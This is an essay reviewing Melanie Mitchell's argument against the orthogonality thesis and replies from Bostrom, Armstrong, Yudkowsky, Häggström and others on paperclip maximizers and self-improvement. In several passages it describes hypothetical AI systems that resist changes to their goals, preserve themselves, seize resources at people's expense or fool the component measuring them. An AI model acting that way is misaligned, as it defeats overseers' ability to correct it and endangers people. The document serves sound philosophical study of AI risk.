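# Melanie Mitchell's objection to the idea of an isolated superintelligence with alien goals

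## The orthogonality thesis and what Mitchell wrote against it

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out under that name in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. A machine far more intelligent than any human might therefore care only about the number of paper clips in the world. Many people who fear that advanced AI could destroy humanity rely on the thesis, because it implies that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be a decent one. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks the thesis rests on a mistaken picture of intelligence. In three short pieces for general readers, published between 2019 and 2024, she argued that intelligence and goals develop together, in a society and a culture, and that science gives little reason to expect one without the other.

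### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom (2012) stated the core of the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, and a point's position on one doesn't determine its position on the other. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Most people want money for what it buys, so it isn't a final goal for them, but freedom from pain probably is.

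Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a narrower sense than the everyday one, to mean instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, whatever the ends are. His example is a man imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his own pleasures and pains in the ordinary way but is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner, which is all that "intelligence" requires in this debate. Bostrom could therefore agree that a machine obsessed with paper clips would be unwise without giving up his thesis.

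Bostrom also qualified the thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. He conceded more in a footnote, where he wrote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible. People who knew how to build a superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest) might still not find it easy in practice to give it a chosen goal.

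Bostrom motivates the thesis by asking readers to picture the space of all possible minds. Human minds form a small, tight cluster in it. Even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close together, because their brains are almost identical. An extraterrestrial would be further away, but it would presumably have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury and offspring. If it belonged to a social species, it might also resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. An artificial mind, Bostrom writes, "need not care intrinsically about any of those things". Bostrom thus agrees with Mitchell that a mind's history shapes what it wants and that a social history tends to produce social motives. They disagree about whether a machine could become intelligent without such a history.

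### From a strange goal to a dangerous one

The orthogonality thesis alone implies only that an intelligent machine could have strange goals. To explain why such a machine could be dangerous, Bostrom adds instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi will calculate more of them if it continues to exist and has more computers, and people may be an obstacle to both.

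The second item on that list explains why the imagined machine resists changes to its goal. If it stopped caring about pi, it would compute fewer decimals, so its current goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that might alter its own goals so that potential partners can trust it. He also observes that people willingly let their goals drift, as when someone decides to have a child and expects to come to value the child for its own sake.

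Even an agent that wants to make just 32 paper clips could keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that it really has made 32. Bostrom's most extreme conclusions apply most clearly to what he calls a singleton, a superintelligence with no serious rivals or opposition, and not to every agent. An agent that has similarly powerful rivals, or that can't expand easily, might gain too little from unlimited expansion to pursue it. The agent's isolation, as well as its bizarre goal, therefore makes the scenario frightening.

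The standard illustration is the paperclip maximizer, a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paper clips because making them is its only final goal. The encyclopedia-style entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) traces it to a paper Bostrom wrote in 2003 and explains that paper clips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because they carry none of the emotional weight of curing cancer or winning a war. The machine bears people no malice but has a use for the matter they are made of.

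In Bostrom's 2012 paper, the machine's goal is to make more paper clips, and it could know that its makers wanted something else. Popular retellings often add a misunderstanding, in which the machine follows a badly worded order too literally.

### Possible, buildable, uncomplicated, likely

Writers use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of quite different strength, so an objection that refutes one may not refute another.

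The most cautious claim is Bostrom's own, that such a mind is possible. One of his examples is an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Refuting him would take an argument that no intelligent system with that goal could exist, however it was built. Facts about how human minds develop, even well-established ones, cannot prove this on their own.

A year later, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Bostrom's Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong turned from minds that could exist to minds that people could build. He first conceded that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". It is hard to see how an agent that wanted to be much less efficient could have become intelligent, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. He then argued that if humans can build human-level AI at all, high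 intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the final goals that such an AI could have. On Armstrong's view, if a team has built a machine that can run a company and write a decent novel, very little prevents a machine of the same ability from having ice cream production as its final goal.

Armstrong calls this thesis weaker than the original because "extremely little" leaves room for exceptions, and he does not claim to have proved it for machines that people could build. It is bolder in another respect, because it is a claim about engineering as well as logic. Evidence about how minds get their goals therefore becomes relevant.

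Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes a weak and a strong form of the thesis in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum. The weak form, which is close to Bostrom's version, holds that if a goal is achievable, then "somewhere in the design space is an agent that optimizes that goal". The strong form, which is associated with Yudkowsky, is the boldest version of the thesis. It holds that there is "no extra difficulty or complication in the existence of an intelligent agent" with a given goal, beyond the difficulty of working out how to achieve the goal.

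Yudkowsky's example is an alien who credibly offers a million dollars for every paper clip. People would have no special intellectual trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would still remember to eat. Yudkowsky claims that an agent that wanted paper clips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as people who did it for the money. The agent would not have to be twisted, or blind to some fact about itself. The claim would be false if, for example, a paperclip maximizer could keep its goal only by failing to notice how pointless the goal was, and that failure made it less intelligent in general. The claim doesn't cover goals that nobody could pursue effectively, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

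In his present wording of the strong form, Yudkowsky denies any extra difficulty in "the existence of" an agent to pursue a goal, whereas the older wording denied any extra difficulty in "creating" one. The summary "building an AI with a bizarre goal is no harder than building one with any other goal" therefore fits the older wording better. The page's revision history shows the change and lists edits by Morpheus, Yudkowsky and Bensinger. The number of characters added and removed matches an edit that Yudkowsky made on 19 November 2023.

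The newer wording covers how complicated the finished agent would have to be, but not how hard it would be for people to produce one. Yudkowsky notes that the thesis is not meant to hold for "every way of constructing agents". If the only workable method turned out to be raising a machine in human company, its builders might find it very hard to instil a love of paper clips. That would count against the older wording but not the newer one.

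None of these claims implies that a paperclip maximizer, or anything like one, is likely. Yudkowsky says explicitly that orthogonality has no bearing on what a human researcher would want to build. Armstrong expects the first advanced AIs to come from particular teams using particular methods, probably aiming for a narrow range of possible goals. He thinks the thesis is useful to those teams as little more than a warning that intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

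Anyone who thinks disaster is probable needs premises beyond the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom offered one in 2012, when he wrote that a superintelligence devoted to calculating the decimals of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. This is a claim about engineering, and the thesis could still be true if the claim were false.

### Mitchell's three texts

Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico known for studying complex systems. She received her doctorate in computer science from the University of Michigan in 1990, and her early papers with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter are about Copycat, a computer model of how people make analogies. Abstraction and analogy, in humans and machines, remain her main subjects. She therefore approaches the question of superintelligence after decades of trying to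 get machines to do things that people find easy. The three texts date from November 2019, December 2022 and 21 March 2024, according to the list of *Essays and Book Reviews* on her website.

The first was an opinion piece in the New York Times, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*. In it, Mitchell answered Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* had just come out. Russell had imagined a climate-control system that lowers carbon dioxide by getting rid of the human population. Mitchell does not mention orthogonality by name, but she denies that anyone could easily "insert" objectives into a generally intelligent machine, because, she argues, the objectives would develop along with the rest of its intelligence.

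Three years later, Mitchell addressed the thesis directly in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* She names it, quotes Bostrom's formulation, pairs it with instrumental convergence, and then asks, "Yet could intelligence work this way?" She answers that nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility.

Mitchell also reads more into the thesis than Bostrom put there. She describes a machine that has become superintelligent with no goals of its own and is "waiting for goals to be inserted by humans", and she presents this as in keeping with orthogonality. But Bostrom's claim is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it also allows for a machine that acquired its intelligence and a bizarre goal together, through the same process. An argument that intelligence can't develop without goals therefore doesn't by itself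 count against orthogonality.

The best known of the three, *Debates on the Nature of Artificial General Intelligence*, appeared in the journal Science. Its subject is whether "artificial general intelligence", roughly a machine with abilities as broad as a human's, is a coherent idea. Mitchell discusses the paper-clip story and the idea of an AI that rapidly improves its own software, and she contrasts both with what cognitive scientists believe about people. She doesn't name the orthogonality thesis or state it in other words.

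Reading the Science column as an objection to the orthogonality thesis is therefore an inference. It is a fair one if the column is read together with the Quanta Magazine column, which makes much the same argument against the thesis by name. On its own, the Science column argues against a scenario in which a single machine makes itself vastly more intelligent and pursues one fixed goal to the end. A reader could accept all of it and still hold that such a machine is possible in Bostrom's sense.

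In an August 2026 podcast interview, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, Mitchell describes today's AI as a form of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human cognitive mechanisms, and proposes studying it with methods psychologists use on babies and animals. This does not contradict her earlier objection, because an alien way of thinking is not the same as an alien goal. Still, the more alien the mechanisms are, the less one can safely infer about machines from the way human intelligence develops.

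### A different objection from the moral one

An older objection to orthogonality, easily confused with Mitchell's, is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is morally right and then do it. Armstrong found this view "surprisingly common". He cites A. Kornai, who drew on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents. He also cites another author who held that certain moral systems are attractors, towards which AIs would drift from a wide range of starting points.

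Bostrom had already argued that even if moral facts exist and motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine could be brilliant at choosing means to ends and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. Yudkowsky argues more bluntly that if a machine can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that would capture a star's energy, it makes no practical difference whether philosophers agree to call it intelligent.

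Mitchell's objection does not depend on moral facts. She makes a claim about how intelligence and goals develop, which does not imply that the goals must be good. Her argument allows that a machine that grew up in a cruel society might acquire cruel aims. Bostrom's point about a missing moral faculty therefore does not answer her. To answer her, he would have to show that a machine can acquire general competence without growing up in a society.

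The two objections do resemble each other in Mitchell's 2019 piece, where she predicts that common sense, values and social judgment would temper a machine's pursuit of its objectives. But her reason is that general intelligence cannot exist without these qualities, not that the machine would discover a moral truth and obey it.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) has since made a similar argument from biology. It holds that perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" and paper-clip scenarios are "highly unrealistic". This is a claim about how likely such scenarios are, and it rests on how intelligence arose in living things. It applies to AI only if building a mind is enough like evolving one. Mitchell's argument needs a similar link between how humans are brought up and how machines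 are made.

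## Mitchell's case that intelligence and goals grow out of social life

Mitchell's case has six steps when her three texts are combined, though none of them includes every step or sets out the argument as a list of premises. The first five steps come from the Science column, and the conclusion from her 2022 Quanta Magazine column.

1. Intelligence is not one quantity that someone could turn up or down with a dial. It is a mixture of general and specialized abilities, most of which suit a particular evolutionary niche.
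2. The "cognitive" part of intelligence, which AI companies hope to reproduce, may not be separable from the body and the emotions.
3. An individual's intelligence relies heavily on taking part in a society and a culture. Understanding other people, coordinating with them and learning from them probably do more for a person's success than "optimization power" does.
4. People do not spend their lives optimizing fixed goals. Their goals form out of innate needs and the same social and cultural environment that supports their intelligence.
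5. Greater intelligence gives people better insight into what others intend and into the likely effects of their own acts, and they change their acts accordingly.
6. A generally intelligent machine's goals would therefore probably have to develop through "its own social and cultural upbringing", and its makers could not easily insert them.

Mitchell's argument is strongest where she traces intelligence and goals to a common source. A child who learns to bargain or ask for help is learning how to get things done, and also what other people value and what they won't forgive. If general intelligence can come only from lessons like these, nobody could produce a paperclip maximizer, a mind that had learned all of people's methods without acquiring any of their concerns.

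The claim about insight is weaker on its own. A swindler reads other people's intentions very well and adjusts his behaviour to take their money. Insight restrains people only if they already care about those they might harm. Mitchell therefore needs her account of where goals come from to explain why a clever machine would hold back. But she also quotes Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, as saying that taking over the universe would be a laughable step towards almost any human goal.

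### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

Mitchell links to three academic works to support what she writes about bodies and cultures. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) ran the only experiment among them, reported in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, to find out why humans can do so much that other apes can't. One possibility is that a bigger brain makes people better at everything, from memory to planning. The other, which the researchers call the cultural intelligence hypothesis, is that humans have a special early talent for learning from and communicating with others, and use it to acquire most of their other distinctive skills.

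Comparing small children with apes can distinguish the two hypotheses. If humans are more intelligent across the board, a child should beat an ape by a similar margin on every kind of task. If the cultural hypothesis is right, a child still years away from school should be ahead on social tasks and roughly level on the rest.

The team gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten were physical tasks, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two quantities was larger. Six were social tasks, such as following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying and failing to do. Each child or ape took three to five hours, spread over several days, to finish all the tasks.

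| Share correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks overall but did far worse on the stick task. Learning from a demonstration accounts for about two thirds of the children's lead on the social tasks, though it makes up only a third of the social score. This fits Mitchell's claim well, since she thinks learning from other people matters most.

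Herrmann and colleagues raise a doubt about their own interpretation. The children also beat the apes on several tasks about physical causes, so humans may be better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The tests might also have favoured the children because humans designed and ran them all. However, earlier studies with the same social tasks had found no significant difference in how apes performed when they dealt with members of their own species.

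The experiment does not fully support Mitchell's case. Every child in it had grown up among people and had been talking for about a year, so it shows an early talent for social learning but not what would happen to a child who had nobody to learn from. Herrmann and colleagues predict that such a child "would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills", which is close to Mitchell's view, but this is part of their hypothesis and none of the tasks tested it. They also did not study how the children acquired their goals, so the results do not directly support the claim that goals form in the same way as abilities.

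The findings don't settle whether a machine would have to acquire culture as a child does, among other people. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, argue that a language contains abstractions developed over many generations, and that a sufficiently powerful learner, "whether biological or artificial", could recover many of them from exposure to language. If so, Mitchell is right that intelligence draws on culture, but a machine might acquire that culture by reading, without being brought up by anyone.

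### Bodies and cultures

The work Mitchell cites on the body is Barsalou (2020), *Challenges and Opportunities for Grounding Cognition*, a review of the grounded cognition research programme. It rejects what some psychologists call the sandwich model, in which thinking is a self-contained process between perception and action. In grounded cognition, thinking emerges when mental processes interact with the senses, the body, the physical surroundings and other people. A person's concept of pizza, for example, is spread across the brain areas that processed the look, taste and smell of past pizzas and the pleasure of eating them. Thinking about pizza partly reactivates those areas.

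In this account, when people perceive something, they assess it against their goals, their values and the norms of their group, and the resulting emotion moves them to act. Their action changes the situation, and the cycle begins again. This is the closest any of the three works comes to Mitchell's claim that intelligence and goals are intertwined.

Much of the evidence comes from studies of brain activity, which show that areas that handle perception and movement become active when people think about what words mean. Barsalou concedes that researchers still disagree about what this activity does, although studies of brain damage and brain stimulation increasingly suggest that it affects thought. Researchers also disagree about whether the brain additionally uses abstract symbols that aren't tied to any of the senses. Some prominent findings have failed to replicate, including the action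 compatibility effect, in which people supposedly respond faster to a sentence about pushing something away when the response is itself a push.

Even if the whole programme succeeded, it would not show that a mind needs a body, because a brain that evolved to control a body will probably use the same machinery for thinking whether or not thinking requires it. Barsalou accepts that several kinds of mechanism, including neural networks, can produce symbolic thought, such as combining concepts into propositions. In 2019 Mitchell went well beyond this evidence by suggesting that emotions and "irrational" biases, which look like defects, may be what makes people generally intelligent rather than "narrow savants".

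The third work, Lupyan's (2022) commentary *There is no such thing as culture-free intelligence* in Behavioral and Brain Sciences, criticizes researchers who treat intelligence, memory and vocabulary as natural kinds, meaning categories that exist regardless of human customs. Lupyan argues that complex human traits are cultural products, and that it is "hubris" to think a measurement of them holds for all times and places. His point is mainly about what tests measure. A test score can depend on culture for trivial reasons, such as whether someone has seen that kind of puzzle before, so the commentary only indirectly supports the idea that a mind can't develop without a culture.

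### The thinking computer that can't add fast

Mitchell has a separate argument against recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI system could become vastly more intelligent by repeatedly improving its own design, using each gain to make the next. The argument goes back to *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), in which her former collaborator Douglas Hofstadter asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered, "perhaps not". A human brain performs an enormous amount of calculation, yet nobody can add up a grocery bill by loading the prices into their own neurons. People think at a higher level than their neurons and have no access to what the neurons are doing.

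Mitchell took up the example in 2019, writing that a thinking computer would presumably contain circuits for fast arithmetic but couldn't consciously use them, just as people can't consciously use theirs. She considers this barrier useful, because a mind aware of all its own workings would be too overwhelmed to think about anything else.

In the Science column, she extends the point from using one's own machinery to redesigning it. If human-level intelligence is a complicated combination of abilities that also depends on a society, then a machine's "intelligence" level will probably lack "seamless access" to its "software" level, just as people can't easily re-engineer their brains or genes. People have still become more capable as a group by inventing computers and building schools, libraries and the internet. The AI researcher François Chollet has made a similar argument.

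The extended argument is weaker than Hofstadter's example, which concerns what a mind can do with its own parts from the inside. A surgeon can operate on someone else's brain without sensing her own neurons, and a machine can open the file that contains its code without sensing its own circuits. People can't improve their brains partly because nobody can copy a brain, alter the copy and see whether it works better, the way programmers routinely do with software. A modern neural network is harder to read than ordinary code because nobody wrote its billions of internal numbers by hand, but a machine could still invent a better training method and use it to produce a successor. Mitchell's argument therefore gives a reason to expect that self-improvement would be laborious research, with experiments that fail, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't do that research.

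In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel gives another reason to expect limits. He grants that AI can make the software it runs on more efficient, but argues that a machine can't gain knowledge of the world that its data lack just by working on itself, so at some point it has to test its ideas in the world. That would hold back a machine trying to improve itself in isolation much more than one with access to laboratories.

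Neither argument counts against the orthogonality thesis, because a machine that took fifty years and a great deal of help to become superintelligent could still have making paper clips as its only goal.

### Strange intelligence and value-laden intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) have since given a fuller defence of Mitchell's view that intelligence is not a single quantity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* treats intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count, so equally reasonable formulas could give the same system very different scores. A chess program can't find its way to city hall as a person can, and people can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads or detect electrical fields in water.

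This is a good reason to distrust graphs that plot "intelligence" on a single axis running past the village idiot and Einstein. It is a weaker objection to superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, because a machine that greatly outperformed people in virtually every domain would rank above them under almost any weighting of the domains. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a machine is much less likely than one that combines superhuman abilities with surprising gaps. But a machine with gaps could still be dangerous if it were superb at persuasion and computer hacking.

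Their paper also describes AI as "strange intelligence", stranger than that of an octopus, which at least has a body and needs to find food. This is awkward for Mitchell because, like her own description of today's AI as alien, it makes human childhood a weaker guide to a machine's goals. They also write that an AI's goals are "imposed by its makers", whereas Mitchell doubts that anyone could easily impose goals on a generally intelligent machine.

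Heylighen attacks orthogonality more directly, using the frame problem, the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences, and the real world is far less orderly than chess. Animals cope because their values direct their attention to what matters. An animal spits out a bitterberry without having to work out what the berry would do to it. Heylighen argues that an agent that cared only about paper clips would lack such guidance. It would have to consider every possible obstacle to production, including termites and sunspots, and then every remedy for each, so it would never finish.

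One reply is that the chess programs that beat every human player don't examine all those sequences either. They have learned which positions look promising, and everything they have learned serves the single goal of winning. An intelligent agent does need something to direct its attention, but one odd goal might be enough. Heylighen holds that such shortcuts depend heavily on the particular problem and don't obviously carry over to others. The disagreement is therefore about whether a machine with one narrow goal could learn good enough shortcuts for the whole of the real world, and the number above doesn't settle that.

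Heylighen also reaches his conclusion through reasoning that Mitchell might not accept. He thinks today's language models have no inherent values, but absorb human values from the text they learn from and take their goals from their users. Mitchell expects a generally intelligent machine to have its own goals, which developed along with its abilities. Both think culture plays a large part in shaping the machine, but on Heylighen's account the machine doesn't need to live among people.

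### The premise about machines

All the evidence Mitchell cites for her account of intelligence concerns living things, mostly humans. To draw a conclusion about AI, she must also assume that any machine with general intelligence would depend on a society and a culture for its abilities and form its goals by taking part in them, as humans do.

The best reason to believe the premise is that humans are the clearest example of general intelligence we have studied, and in humans the two things do occur together. The history of AI, some of which Mitchell recounts herself, is evidence against it. Scholars once predicted that a machine would need general human-level intelligence to win at chess, translate or hold a conversation. They were wrong each time, because machines learned to do these things by other means. Mitchell uses this record to warn against trusting intuitions about intelligence,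 but it is also a reason to doubt that machines must develop as humans do to acquire the abilities they still lack.

Mitchell hedges whenever she discusses the premise. In 2019 she wrote "I can't prove it, but I believe" of her view that general intelligence can't do without its apparent shortcomings, and she applied that view only to humans and to machines that "operate in our human world". In her Quanta Magazine column she ties intelligence to goals and culture "in humans, at least", and says only what seems "much more likely" for machines. Her argument about self-improvement in the Science column begins with an "if". Near the end of that column she leaves open whether a science of AI would resemble the science of human intelligence or astrobiology, which makes predictions about unseen life on other planets.

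## How defenders of the orthogonality thesis answer

Mitchell has received direct answers on three occasions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell debated her on a podcast in 2021, and AI safety researchers answered her on internet forums after a public debate in June 2023. Bowen Xu, a doctoral student at Temple University who works on general AI, replied to the Science column two days after it appeared.

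Some of the best arguments against Mitchell's objection predate everything she wrote on the subject, so treating them as answers to her is an inference. Bostrom published his in 2012 and Armstrong in 2013. Yudkowsky wrote *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI.

Unlike the others, Xu isn't defending orthogonality. His reply accompanies his Chinese translation of the column in Mitchell and Xu (2024), *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*. He thinks a general AI should have many goals that nobody fixed in advance, and should learn from its environment what they mean. The goals may conflict, and the system, like a person, has limited resources for pursuing them. He therefore agrees with Mitchell that the paper-clip story doesn't describe such a machine.

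But Xu rejects what Mitchell says about bodies. He treats intelligence as an abstraction from people, animals, swarms and perhaps aliens, one that deliberately leaves out biology. He takes Mitchell to be claiming that machines can't be intelligent at all, which is more than she wrote. He is also describing the kind of machine that he and like-minded researchers want to build. A company that preferred a machine with one fixed goal could ignore them, so his reply neither supports nor weakens the orthogonality thesis.

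### All the evidence comes from one corner

Bostrom says that human minds are a small cluster in a large space of possible minds. If so, nearly all of Mitchell's evidence comes from that cluster. Bostrom borrows an example from Yudkowsky, who describes old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist assumed that a giant insect would find her attractive. People who expect an intelligent machine to share human concerns may be making the same mistake.

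I don't think the comparison is fair, because the artist had no reason to expect insects to desire women, whereas Mitchell gives a reason why machines would acquire social goals.

Being able to conceive of a mind doesn't show that it could exist, so it can't settle whether Mitchell is right. Bostrom writes that one can "easily conceive" of an AI that wants only to count grains of sand, but one can also easily conceive of a perpetual-motion machine, which is physically impossible.

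Armstrong argues that anyone who denies that an efficient agent with a particular goal could exist must also believe that a society which spent a million years trying to build one would fail, and that no course of training or evolutionary pressure could produce one. He starts from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that pursues whatever reward its designer specifies. No computer could run AIXI, but Armstrong imagines a similar agent, with impossibly large resources, designing an AI that could run in the real world and would serve the same goal.

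AIXI is a real difficulty for anyone who thinks competence logically requires a society, because it replaces upbringing with unlimited computation. It doesn't show how well a version with limited computation would perform. If Mitchell is right, a designer who wanted paper clips and had limited resources might find that the best available machine was one with ordinary social motives that made them for pay. Still, Armstrong's list shows how much Mitchell would have to establish to refute the thesis in Bostrom's sense.

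### Understanding people without caring about them

In a 2021 Munk Debate, Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell debated the motion that the quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks of the age (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021). Russell compared AI developers to King Midas. According to the Computing Community Consortium's summary, he argued that a machine with one fixed objective, such as maximizing clicks on a web page, treats the rest of the world as if it didn't matter. Mitchell objected that a machine which burned up all the energy in the universe to finish a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so nobody should call it superintelligent. Russell answered that a powerful system could have goals that were good or bad for people.

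Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "intelligent". Russell used the word for a system that is good at achieving its aims, while Mitchell's use also required some good sense about what to aim at. Her objection matters only if she means it as a claim about minds, that a machine can't be good at achieving its aims without also having that good sense.

Mitchell made a similar appeal to common sense in the 2023 debate, in which she and Yann LeCun of Meta opposed Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). The reply was that "common sense" covers both knowledge of how the world is, such as that ice is slippery, and knowledge of what one ought to do, such as not leaving a toddler alone on a frozen pond. A clever sociopath has both kinds of knowledge, but the second doesn't move him.

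The example of the sociopath, like that of the swindler, is evidence against the claim that insight makes people behave better, but it is weaker evidence against Mitchell's account of where goals come from. The sociopath wants money, comfort or admiration, which are ordinary human goals, and he learned to pursue them among other people. His example doesn't show that understanding can come with a goal as foreign to human life as paper clips.

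### Could it think about everything except its goal?

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use the ambiguity of "intelligence" to object to the whole argument for existential risk. They reconstruct the argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both are true on a charitable reading. But they argue that the first is about a greater degree of human-like general intelligence, while the second is about skill at reaching a goal that someone has supplied. The argument is therefore invalid, because "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises.

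Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved Go program. As long as it considers only the board, it plays superbly and threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it has to look beyond the board and realize, say, that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why a program that can think of that couldn't also realize that some things are more important than winning at Go. An adult who plays chess with a small child can see that crushing the child isn't the point. Müller and Cannon quote Hofstadter on the ability of an intelligent mind to jump out of its task and survey what it has done. Their objection is similar to Mitchell's, but it concerns reflection rather than upbringing.

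The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the machine could have all these thoughts and reject some of them. For example, the statement that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal, is false if "utility" means games of Go won and the number of wins stays the same. A very intelligent machine would see that it is false.

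Häggström repeats Bostrom's point that a paperclip maximizer would judge any new goal by how many paper clips adopting it would produce, and so would nearly always keep its old one. He describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paper clip it can find, but offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paper clips, as big as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise, if the maximizer adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The maximizer agrees because changing its goal will result in more paper clips.

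The reply works against Müller and Cannon if the machine already has a fixed final goal, which Häggström admits is an assumption. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its goal, Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never really have had that goal. He now concedes that this answer is slightly circular, because it presupposes that stable final goals are possible. He also admits that his reasoning would mostly fail if there were moral facts that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then feel compelled to obey.

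Mitchell can challenge the same assumption without appealing to moral facts. Häggström regards people's readiness to revise their goals as a symptom of confusion about what they want, while Mitchell regards it as part of how an intelligent creature works. Häggström also mentions a middle position, which Armstrong suggested to him, that a machine's goals change over time and can settle in only a limited number of places. Orthogonality implies that they could settle almost anywhere, and the strong moral view implies that they could settle in only one place. Mitchell's position fits best between these two, with a range of goals that minds formed in a society could end up with. Nobody has worked out how wide that range would be.

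### Sociable people, strange goals

Armstrong argues that the range of possible goals would be very wide. Humanity includes saints, serial killers, conceptual artists and people who once watched executions for entertainment. Famous scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to Shirō Ishii, whom Armstrong lists among the few who did evil. Armstrong assumes that if people can build human-level AI, they can build one with a goal similar to any that a human has ever had. They could then make that goal more extreme, for instance by rewarding an artificial saint for ever more saintly behaviour. More speculatively, they might take a mind like that of a charity worker obsessed with saving distant lives, and replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips".

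Mitchell can accept most of this, because she never claimed that upbringing makes people good. The people on Armstrong's list also want many other things, and none of these people is a paperclip maximizer. Only the substitution in the charity worker's mind would contradict her, and Armstrong calls that step speculative.

Armstrong argues more persuasively that a whole society can pursue a goal that none of its members cares about. If a powerful being credibly threatened to destroy humanity unless it achieved G, people would presumably pursue G. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in firms. An eccentric founder might leave a company a fortune on condition that it make as many paper clips as possible, regardless of profit. Its buyers could tell when a steel supplier was bluffing, and its managers would know how to calm an angry workforce, because they had learned these skills in families,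 schools and earlier jobs, just as Mitchell says people do. Even if none of them cared about paper clips, the company would find another way to make them when steel ran short or a factory flooded. By Armstrong's rough test, on which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, the company's goal would be to make paper clips.

Mitchell's side can answer that the staff also limit what the company does. If the directors decided to demolish an inhabited town for the iron underneath it, some employees would resign and others would call the police. That restraint is real but unreliable. As Armstrong points out, people have organized the logistics of genocide for a salary. He also imagines a single machine with the same arrangement, in which a simple component measures progress towards G and punishes or erases the rest of the system, a human-level AI that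 values its own survival above everything. The AI can't resign, although it might learn to fool the measuring component. I think the company is the most persuasive example in this debate because it needs no exotic theory of minds. It shows that skills people acquire socially can serve a goal that nobody acquired socially.

### Feral children and AlphaGo Zero

François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, argued in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a civilization. He wrote that children who grow up in the wild don't develop human intelligence and can't acquire language later. In his view, most of what people call human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. He concluded that a superhuman brain in an ordinary human setting would achieve little more than a clever person does.

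In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky accepts that human children need other people but denies that this tells us much about minds in general. The part of the brain that handles vision doesn't develop properly without light in childhood. Natural selection didn't prevent this, because children reliably grew up with light. If a tenth of them had spent childhood in darkness, he thinks, humans would probably have evolved a visual system that could wire itself up without it. Children also reliably grew up among adults, so much of the mind's development could come to depend on adults. That dependence doesn't show that a mind couldn't develop another way, just as the absence of wheeled animals didn't mean that engineers couldn't build cars.

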